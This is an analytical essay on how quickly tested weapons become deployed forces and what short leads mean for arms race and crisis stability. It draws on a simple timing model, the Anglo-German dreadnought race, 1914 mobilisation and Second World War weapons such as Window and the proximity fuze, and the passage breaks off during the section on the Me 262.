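# Fast Weapons Deployment, Short Leads and Arms Race Stability

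## How a tested prototype becomes a deployed force, and what a lead is worth

In an arms race, a lead is the time between one side's successful test of a weapon and its rival's test of an equivalent. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so the American lead was about four years. The deployment lag is the time from a successful test until a force has the weapon in numbers, with crews who can use it. A few units often take early copies into combat long before then, which can make a weapon famous while it is still rare. Full deployment comes when the weapon equips the whole force that needs it, with crews, supplies and tactics to match. How much a short lead matters depends largely on the deployment lag, which estimates for future weapons put at anywhere from days to more than a decade.

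Some writers expect the lag between a tested prototype and a deployed force to become very short. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud drafted at the University of Maryland in 1997, discusses molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology for building products with atomic precision, including copies of its own factories. Gubrud thought that such factories might complete an arms build-up in as little as a day, and that no state could safely delay once a hostile rival had begun one. Treder (2005), in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, wrote that vast numbers of weapons "could be produced overnight" once a design was approved. More recently, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, point to two widely read essays on how rapid AI progress could turn even a small initial lead into a decisive advantage,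 meaning superiority large and lasting enough to disarm or coerce a rival before it can respond. Gubrud found it implausible that any nation would get so far ahead, but he still regarded rivals' fear of it as the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

The opposing claim is that manufacturing is only one part of the lag, and that the other parts use up a short lead before it gives any military advantage. The usual evidence is the record of large weapons programmes. According to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, 43 major American programmes took an average of 132 months from programme start to initial capability. Another 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to average 149. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, made the same point about AI, saying that its military impact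 depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than the technology. Montgomery (2020), in *Double or Nothing?*, distinguishes between invention, adoption and the transformation of a force, and notes that a military can put new weapons into its old structure and gain very little.

GAO's averages only approximate the lag between a successful test and full deployment. GAO measures from programme start, which can come years before a successful test, to initial operational capability, when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. Full deployment comes well after that. The averages also cover only the costliest systems the Pentagon buys, including submarines and satellites, so they are good evidence that such systems take years but weak evidence about anything small and cheap.

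### From test to force

Engineers tend to build prototypes a few at a time, with little regard for cost. After a successful test, they therefore first have to redesign the weapon so that ordinary workers and machines can turn out identical copies. The manufacturer then needs a factory, tooling, skilled staff and materials, some of which have long delivery times. Next, the buyer runs acceptance tests to check that weapons from the production line do in soldiers' hands what the prototype did on the range. Government lawyers have to review the weapon, and officials have to sign contracts. After delivery, crews learn to operate it, commanders work out how to fight with it, and somebody has to supply ammunition, spare parts and mechanics wherever it goes.

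These steps overlap, so the lag is shorter than their sum. It equals the length of the longest chain of steps that have to wait for one another. If a weapon needs 12 months of production, then 8 of acceptance testing, then 10 of training, the lag is 30 months. Instant production would cut it to 18, and any further cut would have to come from testing and training. This weakens Treder's claim, because his overnight production starts only after the design is approved, and approval may take many of the months.

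A government in a hurry can build the factory and order materials that take a long time to arrive while the prototype is still under test. It can also negotiate the contract early, train instructors on simulators, and have staff officers draft tactics and supply plans before the weapon exists in numbers. But a late test result may force a redesign and make the tooling and the stock worthless. GAO describes an Army programme for augmented-vision headsets that produced nearly 10,000 units of its first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs and are going into storage. The Navy had a similar problem on a larger scale with its Constellation-class frigate. After years of design instability, the Secretary of the Navy cut the programme from 20 ships to two in November 2025.

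The Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway allows programmes five years for rapid prototyping or fielding, and much depends on how mature their technology is at the start. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the pathway with immature technologies, and many of them struggled to mature the technology in time. The F-15EX fighter, which entered with mature technologies, reached full-rate production within the five years. GAO favours iterative development, in which a programme fields a minimum useful version and improves it in cycles. This delivers the first useful version sooner but may not speed up full deployment.

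Other steps cannot start early, however much risk the government accepts. Nobody can test a production weapon before the line has made one. Crews can learn the controls on a simulator, but a battalion cannot exercise with the weapons until they arrive, and commanders cannot learn how the weapons behave in large numbers until enough have been delivered.

Whether legal review delays deployment depends largely on when it starts. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, points out that this duty applies in peacetime as well as in war. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advises in its 2006 guide that lawyers should begin at the concept stage, continue through prototypes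 and testing, and finish before the state signs the production contract. A review that runs alongside the engineering in this way may add no time to the programme, but one that starts only after a successful test could hold up everything that follows. The ICRC also wants technical and field modifications reviewed, which demands more of an army that alters its weapons every few weeks than of one that buys a new tank every thirty years.

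For software the factory all but disappears, since copying takes seconds. Testing, review, training and tactics remain, and Danzig's remark was about those.

### Stability, and two reasons to attack first

An arms race is stable when neither side gains much by surging ahead in numbers or technology. For example, two neighbours might each have 200 missiles in deep shelters when 20 would be enough to wreck the other country. If one builds 50 more, very little changes, and the other has no urgent reason to follow.

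Crisis stability means that neither side gains much by striking or mobilising first once a crisis has begun. Two opposing air forces that park their bombers in open rows lack it, because whichever takes off first can destroy the other on the ground. Hardened shelters would do much to restore it. Montgomery groups arms race stability, crisis stability and first-strike stability together as strategic stability, and defines it by what each party perceives as well as by what is true. A mistaken belief about a rival's lead can therefore upset strategic stability, just as a real lead can.

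Preventive war is war begun now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. For example, a state with the stronger army might bomb its neighbour's half-built missile factories even though the neighbour has no plan to attack anyone. Bargaining theorists argue that such wars happen because the rising side cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Pre-emption is an attack by a side that believes its enemy is about to attack. Gubrud writes that American nuclear posture in the 1950s relied on being ready to launch a massive pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union if a major war looked inevitable.

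A preventive attack responds to a threat expected in a year or a decade, and a pre-emptive attack to one that is imminent. Fast deployment would blur this distinction, because a state whose rival can arm in three weeks expects to be weaker in three weeks, and has to decide whether to start a preventive war about as urgently as it would decide whether to pre-empt. Gubrud, for example, imagines an established superpower that feels compelled to attack a competitor it sees building up fast. He calls that attack pre-emptive, although it is preventive by the definitions here.

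### A simple model of a short lead

Some arithmetic helps show where the two camps disagree. The model here is an unpublished illustration made for this text, and it leaves out nearly everything except time.

Two rivals each need R months to build up evenly from nothing to a full force, and one of them starts L months before the other. While the leader builds alone it adds 1/R of a full force every month, so by the time the follower starts, the gap between them is L/R. From then on both build at the same rate and the gap stays where it is. When the leader finishes, the follower uses the last L months to close it. The largest gap is therefore L/R of a full force, or the whole force if L is greater than R. For a lead of one month:

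| Months each side needs for a full force (R) | Largest gap | Follower's force when the leader finishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1.7% of a full force | 98.3% |
| 12 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

In every row, the follower reaches each level of strength a month after the leader, whether the whole build-up takes five years or four weeks. A faster build-up increases the size of the leader's advantage without extending the head start.

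In the last row, the leader has a complete force and the follower has nothing only for an instant, because the follower starts building at that moment and has half a force two weeks later. One side is fully armed while the other has none of the new weapon for L minus R months. To get two weeks of that from a one-month lead, the leader has to complete its build-up in the other two weeks. The strong form of the fast claim therefore requires a build-up well under a month, which is much faster than "quick by present standards".

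The assumption of even growth favours the sceptics. If factories copy themselves, output grows by doubling, and Gubrud estimates that each generation the follower loses leaves it at roughly a two-to-one disadvantage. Under even growth, the ratio moves towards one to one. With R at 60 months, a leader one month ahead has twice the follower's force at the end of the second month, but that is 3.3% of a full force against 1.7%, and the older weapons on both sides would probably outweigh the difference. After a year the ratio is 12 to 11.

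The model so far also gives both sides the same deployment lag, the time from a test to a fielded force. If the side that tests first has a lag of 36 months and its rival, testing a month later, has a lag of 30, the rival fields its force in month 31, five months before the first side. In general, the side that tests second fields first whenever its lag is shorter by more than the lead. With a one-month lead, a difference of just over a month is enough, and weapons programmes can slip by much more than that. GAO reported in its previous annual review that six programmes had put off their initial capability by more than 12 months, and the first Columbia-class submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date.

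Delays of that size make the order of testing a poor guide to the order of fielding. If both sides have the same average lag, but each side's actual lag varies independently around it on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, the side with a one-month lead in testing fields first only about 52% of the time. With a standard deviation of one week, it fields first more than 99% of the time. A short lead in testing reliably becomes a lead in the field only when lags are nearly equal and easy to predict, which is much more plausible for a process that takes weeks than for one that takes a decade.

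### What a decisive month would need

A one-month lead is decisive only if the gap between the two sides is large, the leader can use it within the month, and the rival cannot retaliate.

If a force is built up at an even rate, a large gap requires deploying the full force in about a month or less. The Pentagon's rapid pathway takes five years, about sixty times too long, and major programmes take even longer on average. Small weapons and software might come closer to a month.

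The side that is ahead must also use its advantage before the gap closes. If the advantage peaks on day 30 and is gone by day 60, it is useful only if that side already has targets, plans and trained crews, and has made the political decision to act. Making a threat is quicker than fighting a war, but a rival that knows its own force is a month behind can respond by stalling. Gubrud, though alarmed, doubted that politicians would dare risk an attack on a large nuclear arsenal. He thought leaders of a democracy would balk even at an unprovoked non-nuclear war against a large power that had lost its nuclear weapons.

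Retaliation is the hardest obstacle to remove, at least between nuclear powers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, observes that for decades no nuclear power could disarm another without provoking devastating retaliation, and argues that a large AI lead could change this. Better tracking is one way this might happen. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, argue that a combination of new technologies could let a state continuously track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, which would weaken deterrence and feed an arms race. Tracking on that scale takes hardware, however, so a state that made a discovery about sensors would still have to build and deploy them before the discovery helped it find submarines.

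Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming strike would mainly need large constellations of surveillance satellites, missile defences in space and better weapons guidance. All of these rest on known technology, but they are currently too expensive or too slow to deploy at the necessary scale. If that is right, the deployment lag is part of what protects nuclear arsenals today, and a state that cut its lag to weeks would open the gap and weaken its rival's deterrent at the same time. The rival could respond with more warheads, better-hidden bases and new delivery systems, and Gubrud expected such measures to prolong deterrence. But he thought a large nuclear power using conventional technology would need about a decade to build up to tens of thousands of warheads.

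## 1905–1914: Battleships built in a year and the fear of a secret German lead

In the early 1900s a battleship usually took about three years to build. HMS Queen, for example, took from March 1901 to March 1904. Portsmouth dockyard laid the keel of HMS Dreadnought on 2 October 1905, launched her in February 1906, and sent her to sea for trials on 3 October, a year and a day after starting. She joined the fleet that December, 14 months after her keel was laid. Admiral John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wanted the fast construction to show other countries that Britain could stay ahead in ships of this new type.

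The 14 months exclude work done before the official start. A committee under Fisher began settling the design in January 1905. The yard started stockpiling material and making parts in May, the Admiralty ordered the guns and turrets in July, and workers had put in about 6,000 man-weeks before construction officially began. Designers had also simplified the hull to use only a few standard thicknesses of plate. After the official start, about 3,000 men worked 69 hours a week instead of the usual 48. Counting from the first stockpiling, the ship took about 19 months, and even that pace was hard to repeat. The same yard needed two years for Neptune, a similar battleship begun in January 1909.

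Older battleships carried four heavy guns and a larger number of lighter ones. At the ranges navies now expected, 6,000 yards or more, gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and they could not tell the splashes of light guns from those of heavy ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as Queen. Her steam turbines gave her 21 knots against Queen's 18. A faster ship can choose the range, so Dreadnought's captain could stay far enough away that an opponent's lighter guns had little effect.

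This devalued every older battleship, and Britain owned the most. Fisher's critics complained that he had thrown away a large lead and invited Germany to start again on equal terms. Samuel Huntington later included this kind of reset in his general theory of arms races. In Fisher's defence, the new type was coming anyway. Japan had laid down a battleship designed for twelve 12-inch guns five months before Dreadnought, though a shortage of guns left it with only four. American designers had been working on an all-big-gun ship since 1904, but the US Navy did not order its first two until March 1906. Britain could probably have delayed the change by about a year, but not prevented it.

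### A lead of 34 months

Germany's first equivalent was Nassau.

| Stage | Dreadnought | Nassau | British lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keel-laying | 2 October 1905 | 22 July 1907 | 22 months |
| Launch | 10 February 1906 | 7 March 1908 | 25 months |
| Entry into service | December 1906 | 1 October 1909 | 34 months |

Germany started 22 months later than Britain and took 12 months longer to build its ship. Britain's lead was about three years, measured by sea trials, the nearest equivalent to a weapons test.

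For most of that time, however, Britain led by only one battleship. The Admiralty held back further orders until Dreadnought had been proven, and the next ship, Bellerophon, did not enter service until February 1909. Three battlecruisers, which carried similar guns but had less armour and more speed, arrived in 1908 and early 1909. By the time Nassau was ready, Britain had at least four of the new battleships, and Germany had three more soon to follow. There were therefore only a few months, in the middle of 1909, when Britain had a small fleet of the new ships (seven, counting the battlecruisers) and Germany had none in service.

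Germany's deployment lag was longer than its shipbuilding time. The Kaiser Wilhelm Canal, which let the fleet move between the Baltic and the North Sea without going round Denmark, was too small for dreadnoughts, and widening it took until the summer of 1914. *Beginning the Great War* (2014), a discussion between Mulligan, Otte and Röhl, includes the claim that the Kaiser's "war council" of December 1912 put off a war until the canal was ready. Historians disagree about how much that meeting decided, but if the claim is right, the canal delayed German strategy for longer than shipbuilding did.

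### The scare of 1909

Germany's Naval Laws fixed the number of big ships in its fleet and the age at which the navy would replace them, and a 1908 amendment raised the building rate to four a year until 1911. Anyone could read the schedule, and foreign attachés could check it by counting keels. British yards also built faster than German ones, and as long as they did, the Admiralty could lay down a ship after Germany did and still finish in time. The Liberal government used this margin to save money, and its 1908 programme included only two big ships.

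In the autumn of 1908 the Admiralty learned that the German navy had promised private yards contracts for two of the 1909 ships, months before the German parliament voted the money. The yards already appeared to be collecting materials. Krupp, which made Germany's heavy naval guns, had reportedly also greatly enlarged its works. H. H. Mulliner, the managing director of Coventry Ordnance Works, had been warning officials about Krupp since 1906. He was not a neutral source, because his firm made heavy guns and mountings and badly wanted Admiralty orders, but the Admiralty had other information that supported his warnings.

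A good yard could put a hull together quickly, but the guns, the armour and above all the revolving mountings took much longer to make, so they determined how long a ship took to build. A navy that ordered these parts early and stored them could lay the keel late and then finish the ship very fast. Fisher had just demonstrated this at Portsmouth, where the orders for guns and turrets went out three months before the keel was laid. If Germany did the same with a whole year's programme, counting keels would no longer give Britain enough warning to respond.

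Germany had no dreadnoughts in service in January 1909, when Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, set out his conclusions to the prime minister, H. H. Asquith. McKenna believed that Germany was secretly running ahead of its programme and would have 13 big ships in the spring of 1911, and probably 21 a year later. He was most alarmed by his conclusion that Germany could now build dreadnoughts as fast as Britain could.

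Britain had 12 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built, building or on order. Ordering four more in 1909 would give it 16 by the spring of 1912, six would give it 18, and eight would give it 20, one fewer than McKenna forecast for Germany. McKenna and the admirals asked for six. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for social reform, thought four were enough. In February Asquith proposed ordering four at once and another four later if German building made them necessary. The government eventually ordered all eight.

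The House of Commons debated the estimates on 16 March. McKenna now said that Germany might have 17 big ships by the spring of 1912, and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, put it at 21 or even 25. The German government replied that it would have 13, and not before late 1912. Few people in Britain believed this, and Conservatives campaigned under the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait". On 26 July McKenna announced that the government would order the second four. By then his case rested largely on news that Austria-Hungary and Italy were planning dreadnoughts, since no firm proof had appeared that Germany was speeding up. Australia and New Zealand also each paid for a battlecruiser.

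In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine big ships in service, seven battleships and two battlecruisers. Britain had about 15, and most of the eight ships from its 1909 programme were still unfinished. Germany reached 13 that October, as its government had said it would.

The reports behind the alarm were mostly accurate. Germany had promised the two contracts early, and Krupp had expanded. The usual explanation for the early contracts is that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, wanted to keep the yards in work and stop them from fixing prices. Outsiders cannot tell from a stockpile whether its owner means to build faster or to buy more cheaply. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that Germany would use all its capacity, when taxes and parliament were keeping construction well below that level. The British order may have persuaded Tirpitz not to try to speed up, but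 he had given the figure of 13 before the second four ships were certain.

Britain could also justify building some ships that might prove unnecessary. If the government had waited for proof and the proof had come in 1911, no yard could have delivered a battleship by the spring of 1912. An unnecessary ship cost about £2 million. But the panic also persuaded many people in Britain that Germany was cheating and many in Germany that Britain was looking for an excuse to build. When the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 to negotiate a naval limit, the Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war, and the British wanted large cuts to the German fleet. Haldane returned without an agreement, and Germany passed another Naval Law that year.

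### July 1914: a lead of days

From 1912, Germany spent more of its money on the army. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) argues that this build-up provoked an even larger one in Russia and France, which made German leaders fear that they would soon be too weak to win.

European armies kept most of their trained men at home as reservists. Mobilising meant calling these men up, arming them and sending them to the frontier by rail. Because the weapons, training and plans already existed, this multiplied an army's strength in about two weeks instead of years. A lead of two or three days was therefore a sizeable part of the deployment lag.

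The crisis began when a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German support, moved to crush Serbia, and Russia took Serbia's side. Russia began secret preparations on 25 and 26 July, then ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on the 29th and a general one on the 30th. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and invaded Belgium on the 4th.

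Van Evera's explanation begins with his finding that every major army before 1914 believed the attacker had the advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had in fact strengthened the defender. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove mathematically that better firearms help the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders each fire once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute, and if everyone fires ten times as fast, they fire 10,000 more. Foch left out that attackers have to cross open ground while defenders fire from behind cover.

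If attack is stronger than defence, a slightly larger army can win a lot of territory, and the side that mobilises first has an advantage. Van Evera collects statements from July 1914 that show leaders thinking this way. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, warned his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, told Austria-Hungary that every hour of delay made things worse. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, thought that falling behind Russia would put East and West Prussia at risk, and perhaps Posen and Silesia too. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, thought Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia because it would still finish sooner, although at other times he too wanted to move first.

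A head start also depends on secrecy, and several governments overestimated how well they could hide their preparations. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently thought that Russia could mobilise without Germany noticing at once. The German ambassador then walked into his ministry carrying one of the red posters that called up the reservists. Germany had firm confirmation of the general mobilisation less than 18 hours after Russia ordered it, and began its own preliminary measures about an hour later. Van Evera estimates that a country could gain at most two to four days by going first. If forces built up evenly over two weeks, that lead would equal 14 to 29% of a full force, which would be worrying mainly if attackers had the advantage.

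His conclusion is more cautious than the title suggests, calling the war pre-emptive only "in some modest measure", mainly because fear of being late helped push Russia and France to mobilise. Germany's plan also required seizing the Belgian fortress of Liège, with its railway bridges and tunnels intact, before the Belgians could prepare its defence, so German mobilisation led almost directly to an attack. He also calls the war partly preventive, citing very direct evidence. In May 1914, Moltke told the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would complete its armaments in two or three years, and that he saw no alternative to fighting while Germany could still win.

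### Did the timetables force the decision?

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects the pre-emptive part of this account. Drawing on newer archival work, he argues that German leaders neither lost control of events nor attacked out of fear that their enemies would move first. He also argues that they did not misjudge what modern war would be like. *The Great War*, an essay in The National Interest, argues that the generals planned offensives despite knowing how strong modern defences were. They did not believe that a continental power could win a long war, and attacking was the only way to keep a war short. If so, they understood the risks of the offensive fairly well when they chose it.

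In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum by Jervis and colleagues, Marc Trachtenberg addresses a different claim, that military schedules forced unwilling politicians into war. He stresses that the Russian government chose to begin its secret preparations on 24 and 25 July, and that the secrecy suggests it knew the risk. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready, so Germany could not simply let those preparations continue.

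Trachtenberg concedes that in the early hours of 30 July Bethmann Hollweg was pressing Austria-Hungary to accept a negotiated settlement, that Britain was offering to help arrange one, and that Russia's general mobilisation later that day ended the attempt. But Bethmann Hollweg had changed course only because he had learned of Russia's partial mobilisation. Military measures had prompted the talks as well as ended them, so it makes little sense to say that the generals interrupted a peaceful negotiation.

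Dale Copeland, whose reply Jervis and colleagues summarise, thinks the argument over who mobilised when is a distraction. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because it expected to decline, while France and Russia mobilised because they believed war was only days away. If he is right, a lead of a few days explains little, because a government that has already decided to fight that summer would do so without pressure from railway timetables.

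Van Evera's evidence is weakened by the fact that many of his quotations come from people who were trying to get their governments to mobilise, and who therefore had reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting. Official statements can also prove little. In Trachtenberg's example, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, took a hard line in meetings with other ministers during the crisis while letting Sazonov know through informal channels how weak Russia was. Still, politicians had to act on the warnings they received, whether or not the generals fully believed them. Fear of losing a few days probably made the final week more rushed and the crisis harder to stop, but it is a much less convincing explanation of why Germany was willing to fight.

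The German general Alexander von Kluck claimed after the war that mobilising three days earlier would probably have brought Germany a more decisive victory over France. He had commanded the right wing of the advance on Paris, which the French and British stopped at the Marne in September 1914, so he had an interest in blaming the timing. The armies then dug in, and the war lasted four more years.

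### What the fleet was worth

Jagow had hoped in February 1914 that the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to defend France, but it did not. When Britain entered the war on 4 August, it had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, and Germany had 17 or 18. The British fleet closed the exits from the North Sea, which cut off most of Germany's overseas trade, and kept the German fleet in harbour for most of the war, but it could not disarm Germany or stop the German army from marching through Belgium.

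The British and German fleets fought their one great battle off Jutland on 31 May 1916. Britain brought 28 dreadnought battleships and nine battlecruisers against Germany's 16 and five. Britain lost more ships and more than twice as many men, but the Germans withdrew to port and the blockade continued. Britain's 34-month lead no longer mattered by then, since German ships were at least as well protected as British ones and newer British classes had far outgrown Dreadnought, which missed the battle because she was being refitted at Portsmouth. The six battleships and two battlecruisers of the 1909 programme were all at Jutland. Without them, and with everything else unchanged, Britain would still have had 22 battleships to Germany's 16.

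## 1939–1945: Weapons fielded in weeks and weapons that came too late

Governments fighting the Second World War dropped most of the procedures that slow new weapons in peacetime. They ordered weapons before tests had finished, rarely let cost stop them, and gave lawyers little say. Even so, the time from a weapon's first successful test to its first combat use ranged from 24 days to a little over two years.

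| Weapon | First successful test | First combat use | Use in numbers | Enemy countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knickebein radio beams (Germany) | Late 1930s | Summer 1940 | September 1940 | Jammers ready in August 1940 |
| Proximity fuze (US) | September 1941 | 5 January 1943 | Late 1943 | None effective during the war |
| Window radar-jamming foil (Britain) | Early 1942 | 24 July 1943 | The same night | New tactics within a month, new radar by early 1944 |
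| Me 262 jet fighter (Germany) | 18 July 1942 | Summer 1944 | Spring 1945, by the dozen | Fighter patrols over its airfields |
| V-2 rocket (Germany) | 3 October 1942 | 8 September 1944 | Autumn 1944 | None in flight |
| Uranium bomb (US) | None before use | 6 August 1945 | Never | None |
| Plutonium bomb (US) | 16 July 1945 | 9 August 1945 | Not before Japan surrendered | None |

The time between a weapon's first successful test and its first use in combat depends on which test is counted. The proximity fuze first worked in September 1941, 16 months before it shot down an enemy aircraft, but its first trial against flying targets was in August 1942, less than five months before.

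### Radio beams over England

Knickebein ("crooked leg") guided German bombers at night with two narrow radio beams. The pilot flew along one and released his bombs where the other crossed it. Germany had to build large ground transmitters, but its bombers already carried the receiver, because their pilots used it to land in bad weather. The whole bomber force could therefore use the beams almost as soon as the transmitters were working.

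An RAF aircraft found one of the beams on 21 June 1940, on a search arranged by R. V. Jones, a young physicist in Air Ministry intelligence. According to an account by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, Jones explained the beams to Churchill and his advisers, and one of them asked why German pilots needed such a thing when British pilots managed without it. Yet a year later, on moonless nights in June and July 1941, fewer than 7% of British crews came within five miles of their targets, according to O'Dell in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*.

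Churchill ordered a jamming organisation, and No. 80 Wing was ready two months later, using some transmitters adapted from hospital equipment. The main night attacks on London began on 7 September, so Britain could jam the beams about two weeks before Germany used them on a large scale.

*The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, says that jamming sent many bombers astray. Fighter Command's wartime despatch, printed in The Gazette, claims that the interference was so subtle that the Germans hardly noticed it. Alfred Price, a historian of electronic warfare, disputed much of this in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). German airmen told him that they could usually hear the beams through the jamming. They were worried because the jamming proved that the British knew where the beams were, and they expected night fighters to be waiting there. The RAF tried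 this a few times and never caught anyone, but most German crews stopped following the beams over England.

A more precise system, X-Gerät, needed special receivers and more training. Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used it, and the unit never had more than about twenty aircraft available. On 14 November 1940 it led the raid that burned the centre of Coventry. Britain already had a few jammers for X-Gerät, but they transmitted a tone of 1,500 hertz instead of 2,000, and the German receivers filtered it out. Intelligence officers discovered the mistake by examining a captured receiver, and engineers corrected it. No later raid on a British city was as concentrated, and the British concluded that the correction had worked.

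Price believed this too until he went to a reunion of Kampfgruppe 100, where none of the radio operators he asked could remember any such jamming. The officer who had set up the beams told him he used to switch on false beams early for the British to jam, and the real ones only minutes before the bombers reached the target. The unit's raid reports mention effective jamming only four times. Price attributes the destruction of Coventry to a full moon, clear weather, old timbered buildings and weak gun defences. If he is right, British intelligence overestimated both the German lead in navigation and its own success in removing it.

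A defence that could shoot bombers down took longer to build. The RAF tested a good airborne radar in August 1940, and in October it opened the first ground station that could direct a fighter close enough to use the radar. Its radar-equipped squadrons did not all have the new set until March 1941. Fighters claimed three night raiders in January and 96 in May, but most of the German bomber force left for the invasion of the Soviet Union in June.

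### The proximity fuze

Anti-aircraft gunners had to estimate how long a shell would take to reach an aircraft and set its fuze to explode at that moment. The proximity fuze removed the need to time the explosion. It was a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in the shell that detected its own signal bouncing back from the target and set off the explosive about 70 feet away.

American scientists began work on the proximity (VT) fuze in August 1940. *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that led the work, records that a complete fuze worked in September 1941 and that a design was ready for a production contract by January 1942. On 12 August 1942, the cruiser USS Cleveland tested the fuze against three remote-controlled aircraft. The test was supposed to last three days, but four shell bursts destroyed all three aircraft on the first day. Factories started assembling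 fuzes that September, at about 500 a day.

The first shipment to the Pacific was 5,000 shells, about eleven days' output after the Navy took a tenth for testing. Three scientists put on naval uniform and went with the shells to teach the crews. On 5 January 1943, USS Helena used the shells to shoot down a Japanese aircraft near Guadalcanal.

Mass production depended on glass radio valves that could survive being fired from a gun. Five companies designed valves that worked. One spent two years on pilot lines and never got beyond laboratory quantities. Another peaked at 4,000 a day and a third at 20,000. A fourth made two million valves, but the project set them aside because their quality varied too much. The fifth reached 260,000 a day. If the project had relied on a single supplier, it would probably have chosen one that could make an excellent prototype but not mass-produce it.

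By the end of 1944, factories were making more than 40,000 fuzes a day, so output had doubled about every four months since production began. A fuze cost $732 in 1942 and $18 in 1945, according to Kolakowski's *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History of the VT*.

Ground troops got the fuze much later because Allied commanders feared that the enemy would recover an unexploded shell on land and copy it. At first they allowed only ships to fire it, and they kept it out of the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six more months. According to Flight Journal, the head of the US Army Air Forces had particular reason to worry, because a German copy could have devastated his bomber formations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to share the fuze with ground forces in June 1944, and American artillery first used it in the Ardennes that December, 23 months after Helena's success. General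 George Patton wrote that it "won the Battle of the Bulge for us". The fuze made artillery much deadlier to men in the open, but the Allies were also helped by German fuel shortages and by clear weather from 23 December, which let their aircraft attack.

### Why Britain kept Window secret

Window was even simpler. It consisted of strips of metal foil, each half as long as a radar's wavelength so that it reflected the signal strongly. About 2,000 strips falling together looked like a heavy bomber on German radar. Churchill, in *The Hinge of Fate*, recalls successful secret trials early in 1942. Bomber Command wanted to use the foil at once, but Fighter Command objected because Germany could easily copy it and British radar was just as vulnerable.

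Germany already had the idea, and *Düppel considerations*, a study named after the German code word for the foil, dates German tests to 1941. The results so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that he banned further experiments, including work on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. Both sides were therefore hiding the foil from an enemy that already knew about it, but the British used the time to develop radar that could cope with it.

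By June 1943 the German bomber force had shrunk and the British one had grown, so Britain had more to gain from Window than Germany did. Churchill and his commanders decided to release it as soon as a German copy could no longer disrupt the invasion of Sicily. On the night of 24 July, 746 bombers dropped 92 million strips on the way to Hamburg. Searchlights moved aimlessly, and the controllers guiding German fighters could not tell which radar echoes were real. The RAF lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5% of the force, compared with 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather a year earlier.

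Losses on the next three raids, all within ten days of the first, were 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%, although a thunderstorm disrupted the last. German controllers noticed that the foil concealed single aircraft but revealed the route of the whole bomber stream, so they stopped guiding fighters one by one and instead broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were going. On 17 August, 24 days after Window's first use, fighters using this method, helped by a bright moon, destroyed about 7% of a force attacking Peenemünde, the German rocket research centre. By early 1944 most German night fighters also carried a new radar, SN-2, which used a wavelength the existing foil did not affect.

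O'Dell gives average losses over Germany of 4.1% in November, 4.4% in December and 6.3% in January, compared with about 5% in the months before Window. These figures are hard to reconcile with Churchill's claim that losses never returned to their earlier level. Window was still worth dropping because it still confused the radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns. When strong winds scattered the foil and the bombers on 24 March 1944, guns shot down 50 of the 72 aircraft lost.

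Britain had waited about 18 months, and men died as a result. Air Vice-Marshal Jack Furner, a bomber navigator that summer, told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that losses of 5% on a raid by 750 aircraft meant about 260 men. Churchill's advisers expected Window to reduce losses by more than a third, or close to 90 men on such a night. But Germany would presumably also have adapted if the RAF had used Window in 1942, so the delay may mainly have moved a few months of advantage from 1942 to 1943. Bomber Command could do far more with those months in 1943, because it had 978 four-engined bombers that July, up from 88 in January 1942. Churchill thought the release came at about the right time, and on that reasoning he was probably right.

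### The jet and the rocket

The Me 262 first flew on jet power alone on 18 July 1942. Senior Luftwaffe officers found it interesting but saw no immediate use for it, and engineers spent the next year changing the airframe. By mid-1943 the airframe was ready but the engines were not. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command counts only 107 aircraft delivered by August 1944, when it says operations began.

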